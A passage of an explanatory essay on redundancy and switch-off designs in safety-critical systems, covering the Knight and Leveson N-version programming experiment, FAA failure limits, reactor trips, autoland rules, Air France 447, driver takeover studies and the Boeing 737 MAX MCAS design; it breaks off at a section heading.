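The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight in 1996 because its main and backup guidance computers had the same design fault. Downer recounts that one computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The identical backup did the same within a fraction of a second, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because a working computer can take over, but when both computers have the same design fault, both shut down and the function is lost.

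N-version programming is an attempt to keep redundant channels from sharing software faults. Several teams write separate programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter compares their results. The expected benefit is large if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

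Students wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that acceptance testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a separate, extensively tested program.

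The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

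Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results with a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults found involved more than one program. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, so even programmers who never meet make mistakes in the same places.

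Voting still improved reliability. Knight and Leveson later reported an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about a 17-fold improvement and close to the limit of 20 in the beta-factor example. If the programs had failed independently, the individual rates imply that groups of three would have failed about once in a million tests instead of about 40 times.

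### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment. They argued that a classroom exercise with a six-page specification was too small and too loosely organised to test their method, and that properly isolated teams, stricter development rules and more testing would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study with six programming languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

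In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, as many had in their experiment. Knight and Leveson had followed the development method of earlier UCLA experiments, and where failure rates were available, their programs were more reliable than UCLA's. The UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ.

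Their best evidence came from a separate, NASA-led team that included Kelly, which tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. The abstract of the team's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that the benefits of redundancy against physical wear do not automatically carry over to software. The NASA programs were developed using a method close to the one the UCLA group recommended, so the result is hard to attribute to careless students.

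Joseph also objected that a voted system gives a wrong result only if the faulty programs produce similar errors. If all three results differ, the voter can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it should has also failed. Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the function may stop. The difference was probably small in this experiment, because the programs produced yes-or-no results, so any two wrong answers to the same question were identical. When Knight and Leveson's group repeated the vote on each result separately, the findings did not change.

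Knight and Leveson objected to calculating reliability by multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs as if their failures were independent. Their experiment does not show that such programs are useless. They limited their conclusion to the application they had tested, and their longest program had only about 1,000 lines.

### Making the channels different, and the price

Design diversity means building redundant channels differently so that one cause is less likely to affect them all. The channels can differ in their software, their computers, or the way their sensors measure the same quantity. Each kind of difference protects against different causes. Three separately written programs may avoid a repeat of the Ariane 5 failure, but if they all read the same frozen vanes, they will all give the same wrong angle.

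Early systems compared the results of different programs mainly to decide when to switch off. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap system, which ran two programs on different microprocessors and disconnected if their results differed by too much for too long. The aircraft could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed.

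Redundant sensors share even fewer faults if they work on different physical principles. An aircraft can measure its height from air pressure, a radar echo or satellite signals, and ice in a pressure tube does not affect a radar altimeter. But the three methods measure slightly different things. A radar altimeter gives the height above the ground below, while a pressure altimeter gives a height derived from the atmosphere. The computer has to convert one into the other before comparing them, and allow for larger differences between healthy sensors, so larger errors also go undetected.

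Using different software in each channel raises a similar difficulty. The UCLA researchers decided against different algorithms for their flight control programs, partly because they could not guarantee that the results would match. A voter works best when healthy channels agree closely, but channels that work in the same way are more likely to fail together. Designers must choose how much disagreement to tolerate in return for protection against shared faults.

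Even very different equipment may be designed with the same assumptions about normal conditions. Downer gives the example of engines built to withstand birds of up to four pounds. A 20-pound swan will damage any of them, however much their designs differ. Physical separation also has limits, because engineers must decide which causes of failure it should protect the channels from. Regulators may disagree about this too. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, the American and European authorities interpreted the same rule on separating redundant wiring differently, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process.

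A company that writes three programs instead of one pays for nearly three times the development work and must test and maintain every version. Different computers and sensors also need their own spare parts and repair procedures. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program written to the same specification. This removes part of the cost, but someone would have to repeat Knight and Leveson's test on such programs to find out how often they fail together.

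In a study of eight programs, cited in Knight and Leveson's reply, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to expose the shared faults that cause correlated failures. Testers may overlook the same unusual cases as programmers.

### Redundancy as a proof of reliability

Downer argues that redundancy in aviation both makes aircraft more reliable and lets manufacturers show regulators a level of reliability that no practical test could demonstrate. Engineers would need to run a system for billions of hours to observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours. But if each of two channels has a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing during some period, and engineers assume that the channels fail independently, they can multiply the probabilities to get a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail, without testing the pair for that long.

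The claim that channels fail independently also needs evidence. Engineers could test both channels together and count how often they fail at once, but such failures would be so rare that the test would again take far too long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise conclude that experiments cannot establish independence between separately written programs at the required level. They consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

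Downer accepts that diverse channels are generally safer than identical ones, but he objects to the precision of the failure estimate, because nobody can reliably measure how different two channels are. The beta-factor model makes the assumption explicit, but an engineer still has to choose β, and the result is roughly proportional to that choice.

Redundant parts can also create new dangers. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft to an explosion or the failure of both engines is about 2.8 per cent. With four, the chance that all engines fail is close to zero, but more engines can explode, so the total rises to about 3.9 per cent. The figures are deliberately unrealistic,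 but Boeing has used similar reasoning to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan makes a broader case, explaining why more guards might make nuclear sites less secure. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he warns that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". An added guard could, for example, be an insider who helps the attackers. Guards may also become less careful because they expect others to notice a threat, and an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

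Sagan's argument applies only partly to machines. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards differ from redundant technical components because they affect each other's performance. An altimeter does not work less well merely because another is on board, but people may become less careful, for instance when an airline postpones a repair because the aircraft still has two working channels. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considers this kind of redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security and recommends an approach based on risk analysis instead. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with increasing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Because he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, it is better evidence that the reasoning is consistent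 than that real guards behave this way.

Engineers can answer these criticisms with the service record. Airliners depend on redundancy throughout, and they very rarely crash because all channels of a function have failed. Joseph made a similar argument when he cited the Airbus A320 as better evidence on N-version programming than a classroom experiment. Downer does not dispute aviation's success. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that people can know how reliable jetliners are in a way they cannot for nuclear reactors.

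The size of the fleets helps explain the difference. Airlines operate thousands of similar aircraft, so a fault that appears once in a few million hours will probably show up on one aircraft while engineers can still correct it on the others. After the Lufthansa flight, Airbus and EASA needed about five weeks to give crews a procedure. But service experience does not confirm the calculated figures either. At its 2008 rate of about 8 million hours a year, the Boeing 737 NG fleet would need 125 years to reach a billion hours. The record is good evidence that redundant designs work well when operators report faults and manufacturers correct them. It is much weaker evidence about a new design, whose engineers must still estimate how many failures its channels will share.

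## When switching a function off is safe

Where a function can safely stop, a disable-on-fault design avoids much of the cost of extra channels. The argument for such a design has five premises:

1. The system detects the fault before it does harm.
2. The aircraft, car or plant is acceptably safe without the function.
3. The switch-off does not itself cause a dangerous disturbance.
4. Whoever takes over knows that the function has stopped and can do its work.
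5. Nobody is likely to need the function while it is off.

The argument fails if any of them is false. For example, an autopilot can disconnect promptly and smoothly and still leave the aircraft in danger if the pilots don't notice.

### Detecting the fault and letting go

If a function malfunctions at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and its monitor detects 99 per cent of malfunctions, undetected malfunctions occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the monitor missed about 18 per cent, as the self-checks of the 737's altimeters did with faults, the rate would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

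One FAA example of an easily overlooked fault is an intermittent short circuit in the path of the monitored signal that defeats the monitor. Under FAA guidance, if a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the manufacturer must also show that the combination of the failure and the loss of its warning is extremely improbable. Losing only the warning counts as a major failure unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

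Whether the aircraft is acceptably safe without the function depends on the severity class of the loss, and the FAA sets a limit for each class.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly smaller safety margins | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
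| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹, and never from a single failure |

Because of these limits, engineers often design a function to switch off when it fails. If losing the function is minor but a malfunction is hazardous, the limits allow the loss to happen about 10,000 times as often as the malfunction. A monitor that switches the function off when it malfunctions therefore makes the limits much easier to meet, and no second channel is needed to keep the function running. If the loss itself is catastrophic, switching off doesn't work and the function needs redundancy.

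Switching a function off can itself cause trouble. An autopilot may compensate for ice on one wing by holding the controls well away from neutral. If it disconnects, it releases them all at once, and the aircraft rolls just as the pilot takes over. Designers can reduce this roll by having the system trim the aircraft continuously, warn the crew when the autopilot nears its limits, or fade out the autopilot's commands over a few seconds. Fading is suitable only if the commands are still correct.

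A single cause can also trigger several protective switch-offs, as it did on Ariane 5. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes overheating protection that disconnects more than one component, for example when a cooling fan shared by two computers fails.

### How long the function is missing

The risk from a missing function depends on how often it stops, how long it stays off and how often someone needs it. If all three are small and independent of each other,

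risk per hour ≈ *λ* × *T* × *n*

where *λ* is the rate at which the function stops, *T* is the average time it then stays off, and *n* is the rate at which situations arise that require it. The product *λT* is the share of operating time during which the function is missing.

For example, a protection function might stop once in 10,000 hours (*λ* = 10⁻⁴ per hour) and be needed once in 100,000 hours (*n* = 10⁻⁵ per hour). If it is off when needed, an accident follows. Flights last two hours. If the system reports the loss at once and technicians repair it before the next flight, the function is off for one hour on average, because the loss can occur at any point in the flight. If the loss is latent, meaning it goes unreported, the function stays off until someone tests it.

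| How people learn of the loss | Average time off | Share of time missing | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate warning, repair after landing | 1 hour | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Test every 10 hours | 5 hours | 1 in 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Test every 1,000 hours | 500 hours | about 1 in 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The same hardware is about 500 times as dangerous in the last row as in the first. A fleet that flies a million hours a year would have an accident every two years instead of every thousand years.

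The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to fit reliable monitoring, wherever practical, for latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Where monitoring isn't practical, it prefers a test at power-up or before the first flight of the day to scheduled maintenance at long intervals. One accepted way to show that exposure is short enough is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1 in 1,000. The function in the example would reach that limit after ten hours.

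The limit becomes stricter when one further failure would cause a catastrophe. If that second failure has a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a latent probability of 1 in 1,000 gives the required 10⁻⁹ per hour. If its rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent probability can be no higher than 1 in 10,000. The function in the example would reach that probability after one hour, so a daily test would not be enough.

The chance that the function will be needed is often the least certain of the three numbers. For conditions the aircraft is designed to meet, such as flying in cloud or landing in very poor visibility, the FAA usually expects manufacturers to use a probability of 1. For rarer events it publishes accepted values, but it lists two for a situation that requires a stall warning. Observation in service gives 1 in 100 flights, while a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre gives 4 in a million. The calculated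 risk of flying without a stall warning therefore varies by a factor of 2,500 depending on which value an engineer uses.

Even a poor protection system can meet a safety limit if it is rarely needed. The FAA puts the rate of cargo compartment fires at 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, so fire protection could be missing about 3 per cent of the time and the rate of unprotected fires would still meet a limit of 10⁻⁹. The guidance prevents this by treating any single failure that disables such protection as at least major, which limits the failure's rate to about 10⁻⁵ per hour, however unlikely a fire is.

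The formula also assumes that the loss and the need are unrelated, but bad weather can cause both. Suppose that the conditions that make the function necessary also cause one in a hundred of the losses in the example. Those losses alone would cause accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the figure in the first row of the table. A quick repair after landing would not prevent these accidents. The FAA tells manufacturers to check for such dependence before they multiply the probabilities.

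### A reactor that can stop

In a nuclear power station, the protective action is a reactor trip, a rapid shutdown of the chain reaction. In many designs, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. When the current stops, the rods fall in under gravity and end the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure therefore also trips the reactor, much as a broken cable drops a semaphore arm to "stop".

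But a pressure sensor that is stuck at a normal reading will not cut the current. Designers therefore use several channels to guard against a failure to trip. They often use two-out-of-four voting, which tolerates two channels that fail to trip or one that trips falsely. One-out-of-four voting would be even less likely to miss a real emergency, but any faulty channel could then stop the station, which interrupts electricity production and exposes the plant to sudden temperature changes.

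If each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not responding when needed, and the channels fail independently, the chance that three or more fail together is about 4 in a billion. If they share 5 per cent of their failures, the chance rises to about 1 in 20,000. Designers therefore like to have different channels measure different quantities, such as pressure and neutron flux, that should each reveal the same emergency.

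The power station as a whole thus has a disable-on-fault design. It can go without producing electricity, but it must always be able to stop, so its off switch has built-in redundancy.

After the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, initially at around 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so cooling has to continue for a long time. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and all three cores melted. A reactor that has shut down is safe only while it is being cooled, so the cooling needs redundancy even though power generation does not.

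### Landing with and without a second system

An aircraft close to the runway can't stop, but for most of the approach it can climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) sets different limits for automatic landing systems depending on whether the landing can continue after a failure.

Like EASA, the FAA normally requires a decision height of at least 50 feet for a fail-passive system. By that height, the pilot must be able to see enough to verify that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway. If the system fails before touchdown, the crew must go around unless the pilot judges that continuing is safer.

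The lowest permitted visibility along the runway for this kind of landing is 600 feet, or about 175 metres. The FAA notes that this is enough to check the aircraft's position at the decision height but not to land by eye without guidance. A pilot who takes over is therefore expected to go around rather than finish the landing by hand, and the aircraft must be able to do this safely from any height down to touchdown.

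A fail-operational landing system has an alert height of at most 200 feet above the runway. If a redundant part of the system or the relevant ground equipment fails above that height, the crew must go around. Below it, the aircraft must be able to complete the landing after any single failure. If the system for steering along the runway is also fail-operational, the crew doesn't need to see the runway before touchdown, and the minimum visibility falls to 300 feet, or 75 metres. Pilots need that visibility mainly to leave the runway and taxi.

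The alert height keeps the exposure to failures short. Suppose each of two landing systems fails once in 10,000 hours, and the aircraft takes 20 seconds to descend from 200 feet and touch down. The chance that a particular system fails in that time is about 6 in 10 million. The FAA accepts the loss of all landing systems below the alert height only if it is extremely remote, about 1 in 10 million or less, and the pilots receive a warning. An aircraft that continued with only one working system would exceed this limit. If both systems are working at 200 feet and fail independently, the chance that both fail before touchdown is about 3 in 10 trillion. If 5 per cent of each system's failures affect both, the chance rises to about 3 in 100 million, which still meets the limit.

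One fail-operational system that the FAA describes has two fail-passive autopilots, each with two channels, and works like the two self-checking pairs described earlier. Another has three autopilots, so two can still check each other after one fails.

After touchdown, the aircraft must stay on the runway, so the FAA's visibility limits take account of both the landing system and the system that steers the aircraft on the ground.

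| Landing system | Steering system after touchdown | Lowest visibility at touchdown | Lowest visibility at mid-runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-passive or fail-operational | None | 600 ft | 600 ft |
| Fail-passive | Fail-passive or fail-operational | 600 ft | 400 ft |
| Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 400 ft | 400 ft |
| Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 300 ft | 300 ft |

The pilot needs 400 feet of visibility to steer by hand if a fail-passive steering system disconnects at speed. The visibility limits are therefore meant to ensure that the pilot can see well enough to take over.

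### Between full operation and off

A designer can also limit how far a faulty function can move a control before the fault is detected, by giving the function authority over only part of the control's range. In the earlier example, a faulty command could move a surface 15 degrees before the system reacted. A mechanical stop could limit that movement to 3 degrees, even if the monitor never reacted. However, a healthy function then can't provide a larger correction when one is needed. The limit must also apply to the total movement, because ten separate commands of 3 degrees in the same direction would otherwise move the surface 30 degrees.

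The FAA lists limiting the effects of a failure among the techniques of fail-safe design, but considers one technique alone seldom enough. Its rule for wheel brakes sets a similar limit by allowing the braking distance to at most double after a single failure. The brakes then remain usable in a reduced mode.

A reduced mode can also discard only the inputs that have become doubtful, as the Airbus Alternate Law does. This is often better than switching everything off, but the crew or driver has to know which functions remain. If a car drops from full assistance to speed control alone, a driver who missed the message about the steering may think it is working normally.

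The designer must decide whether a function that has switched off can return during the same trip. A latching design keeps it off until someone resets it, perhaps after a test on the ground, while a re-engaging design restores it when its inputs look healthy again.

Suppose a loose connector gives false data for one second in every minute, and the monitor takes half a second to react. A function that re-engages each time acts on false data for about 30 seconds in an hour and switches on and off 60 times. A function that latches off after the first fault acts on false data for half a second and then stays off. The A330's filter on Qantas flight 72 had a comparable weakness to the re-engaging function, because it resumed accepting new data just as another spike arrived.

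But a latch can keep a function off long after a brief fault has cleared. If ice blocks a sensor for ten seconds at the start of an eight-hour flight, a latching function stays off nearly 3,000 times as long as the fault lasts. By the formula above, the risk from its absence rises in the same proportion. One compromise is to let the function re-engage once or twice, after a longer period of good data, and latch it off if the fault returns. Another is to leave the reset to the crew, which works only if they can tell whether the fault has gone.

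### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, the sequence began with the pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes that an aircraft uses to measure its airspeed. Ice crystals had probably blocked them.

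The captain had left the cockpit at about 02:02, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 02:10:05 the speed readings became wrong and some of the automatic systems disconnected. These included the autopilot and the automatic thrust control, according to Flying. The flight controls also changed to Alternate Law. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilot flying then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and the aircraft left its flight envelope (the range of speeds and attitudes in which it can fly normally) less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was in a stall when the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and stayed stalled until it hit the sea at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the first wrong reading.

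The fault detection had worked, since the computers recognised that the measured speeds were inconsistent and the autopilot disengaged. Keeping it engaged could have been worse, as in the Turkish Airlines case, where the autothrottle kept operating on a false height. More probes of the same type might not have helped, because they would have met the same ice. The aircraft could fly without its autopilot, the inconsistency was temporary, and the crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed.

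The takeover failed. The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with that procedure, did not recognise the approach to the stall, and never diagnosed the stall. The monitoring pilot noticed the deviation late. AVweb adds that neither co-pilot had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with doubtful speed readings. Flying quotes the investigators as saying that the pilots were "completely surprised" and eventually lost all cognitive control of the situation.

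The same event that disconnected the autopilot also removed protection that might have prevented the stall. In Alternate Law, the A330 warns of a stall, but its computers no longer keep the pilot from flying into one. This left two surprised pilots over the Atlantic with less protection against their own errors. On Lufthansa flight 1829 five years later, the change to Alternate Law gave the crew back normal control. The reduced mode suited a calm, prepared crew dealing with false angle-of-attack data.

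A safety case for a disconnection includes the crew as a component, so the case is wrong if the crew fails under foreseeable conditions, whoever is to blame. This applies even if the accident is read mainly as pilot error, a possible reading because most of the events in the BEA's causal sequence are things the crew did or failed to do. The BEA's 41 recommendations reflect this, and cover certification, cockpit design and flight simulators as well as pilot training.

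The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of a crew error, so it does not ask manufacturers to calculate one. Specialists check that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. If so, and if the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. This is close to a yes-or-no decision, although a real crew's probability of success lies somewhere between zero and one. The 2024 guidance also tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not to use crew action in place of proper system design. Assumptions about how pilots would respond were a central issue in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

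### How quickly people take over

Researchers have measured takeover most often in cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a video, but must take control when the car signals. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. They measure takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first conscious input, usually when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent.

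The main meta-analysis that *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) draws on is by Zhang and colleagues (2019) and, according to the paper's reference list, covers 129 studies. Mean takeover times across 520 takeover cases averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the average alone is of little use to a designer.

Some of the variation comes from traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, and older drivers were about as fast as young ones. Li and colleagues (2018), however, found that among drivers who had been reading, older ones needed 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. In a study by Yoon and colleagues (2019), drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds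 on average after a visual warning alone and 2.11 seconds after a visual warning with sound.

Takeover times in real cars differ from those in simulators. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data. The drivers were probably supervising test vehicles and ready to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

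A safe design also has to allow for slow drivers. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long tail on the slow side. Körber's young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such data, about one driver in ten would need more than 5 seconds, one in a hundred more than 7, and one in a thousand more than 9. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 270 metres in 9 seconds.

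Liang and colleagues find that takeover results improve when drivers get more time than they need, but worsen again when the request comes much too early. Drivers may then take it for a false alarm. Drivers who get very little time respond faster but worse because they overreact, so a short takeover time can be a sign of a bad takeover.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) likewise cites earlier work showing that time alone doesn't describe safety, since mental load and understanding of the situation also matter. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel after about the same time in different scenarios, but they need longer to start controlling the car deliberately. Newer experiments are designed to measure this difference. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a simulator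 study with three traffic densities and three secondary tasks, in which researchers record reaction times, eye movements, questionnaire answers and the quality of the takeover.

Air France 447 fits this evidence in one respect, because the crew had more trouble understanding what was happening than responding quickly. The driving results don't apply directly to pilots, though. Airline crews train for failures and normally have more time to respond in cruise, but they may have to diagnose a much more complex system.

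Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. This is promising when the car can detect its limit in advance, such as the end of a mapped motorway, but a sudden fault comes without warning. Tordeux and colleagues' example for brakes allowed 160 milliseconds to transfer control, about one-seventeenth of the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. For a function like braking, the system must keep working on its own until the driver is ready. A disable-on-fault design may therefore need enough redundancy to keep the function working during the handover, and a driverless car needs it until the car has stopped.

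### The disconnections that end well

Accident reports give a distorted picture of how people cope with disconnections, because they seldom cover flights on which the crew simply takes over and lands. The BEA also studied other A330 and A340 flights on which the speed readings had temporarily failed in cruise. Air France 447 is the only A330 or A340 flight to have crashed after such a failure. The crews in the four incidents comparable to the Turkish Airlines accident also recovered.

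This record supports keeping disconnection as an option, but it isn't enough to demonstrate risks as low as aviation requires. Suppose an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly once in 10,000 hours, and a failed takeover is catastrophic. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, crews may fail to take over no more than once in 100,000 disconnections. Showing this from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300,000 disconnections without an accident, or three billion flight hours.

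The average also combines very different takeovers. After a fail-passive landing system disconnects, the crew has a clear instruction to go around. The FAA counts this manoeuvre as part of normal operation, and crews perform it on about 1 flight in 1,400 for various reasons. Hand-flying an airliner at 35,000 feet without reliable speed readings is far less familiar, and the co-pilots of Air France 447 had never trained for it. Good results when crews take over to go around are therefore weak evidence about takeovers like that one.

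## Three designs of the same function on the Boeing 737 MAX

The first design of the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim function relied on the pilots to stop the function when it malfunctioned. After two fatal accidents, Boeing redesigned it to switch itself off when its two sensors disagree. A third design, which the FAA certified in October 2026 on the largest version of the aircraft, adds software meant to identify the faulty sensor. The function does much the same job in all three designs, so they show different ways of handling the same fault.

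### What MCAS is for

The 737 MAX has the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because of its engines, which are larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, and sit higher and further forward. According to the FAA's summary of its review of the aircraft (2020), the engines make the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as close to a stall or in a tight, fast turn. FAA rules require aircraft to be designed so that the pilot must pull harder as the angle of attack increases, and the 737 MAX would not meet them without MCAS.

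MCAS operates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. When the angle of attack passes a threshold, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser in the nose-down direction at 0.27 degrees a second, so the pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up. One command can move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds. MCAS reverses the movement once the angle of attack has fallen.

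The aircraft should never reach such an angle in normal flight, so most flights would be no different without MCAS. A malfunction is much more serious than not having MCAS at all. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser, and if the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators can't counteract it.

### One sensor, with the pilots as the safeguard

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose. Seattle Times reporter Dominic Gates explained in *FAA cautions airlines on maintenance of sensors* that MCAS, in its first design, used only one of them on each flight.

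According to The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS*, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, an early version of MCAS activated only if one sensor measured a high angle of attack and another a high g-force, the load that people on board feel in a tight turn. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition and raised the largest single movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Both changes suit a slow approach to a stall, in which the g-force is not high and the stabiliser has less effect. But they also meant that one false angle reading could start MCAS and make it move the stabiliser four times as far as before. Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA understated the system's power.

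MCAS could also repeat its command, and Boeing had limited the size of each command but not their total. Pilots could counteract MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it reset when they released the switches and acted again five seconds later if the measured angle was still high. A pilot who reversed 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command would be 3 degrees out of trim after three rounds.

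Boeing classed an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. This made a single sensor easier to justify, because the FAA prohibits single failures only if their effects would be catastrophic. Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the uncommanded movement and correct it at once, but it left MCAS out of their manuals. The Seattle Times reported that Boeing's engineers considered a hazardous malfunction, the next class up, almost inconceivable and treated the pilots as the main safeguard.

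Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme, signed off on the aircraft's technical configuration but later told congressional investigators that he had been unaware of crucial details of MCAS (Gates, *737 Max engineer didn’t know details of flight control system*).

### Two accidents in five months

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes before mechanics installed it. The vane's electrical circuit worked, so the aircraft's computers accepted its falsely high readings as valid, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

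The aircraft had behaved in the same way on its previous flight. That crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, which also disabled MCAS, and continued to their destination. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem and handle it with existing procedures. On 7 November it ordered crews to use a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. One crew's success was weak evidence for relying on pilots, since the next crew had not coped with the same fault.

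On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll of the two accidents to 346. According to The Seattle Times, the crew decided to use the cutout switches only 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. At one point MCAS had moved the stabiliser to 0.4 on a scale where 4.7 is level flight and 0 is fully nose-down.

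With the motor disconnected, the pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which later required Boeing's redesign, attributes the high forces on that wheel to the badly positioned stabiliser combined with excessive speed. AVweb's *FAA Engineer Says MCAS Should Be Scrapped* reports the argument of Joe Jacobsen, a retired FAA safety engineer, that the speed was partly due to the same false angle reading, which he says kept the automatic throttle at full thrust. If he is right, the fault caused the dive and also made it harder for the pilots to recover.

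Some physical damage to a vane also produces the kind of error that starts MCAS. The FAA explains that if the vane breaks off, a counterweight inside the sensor falls and the sensor gives a high angle of attack. Gravity makes a railway semaphore fail safely, but here it moves the reading towards the value that made the first design of MCAS push the nose down.

### The pilots' other alarms

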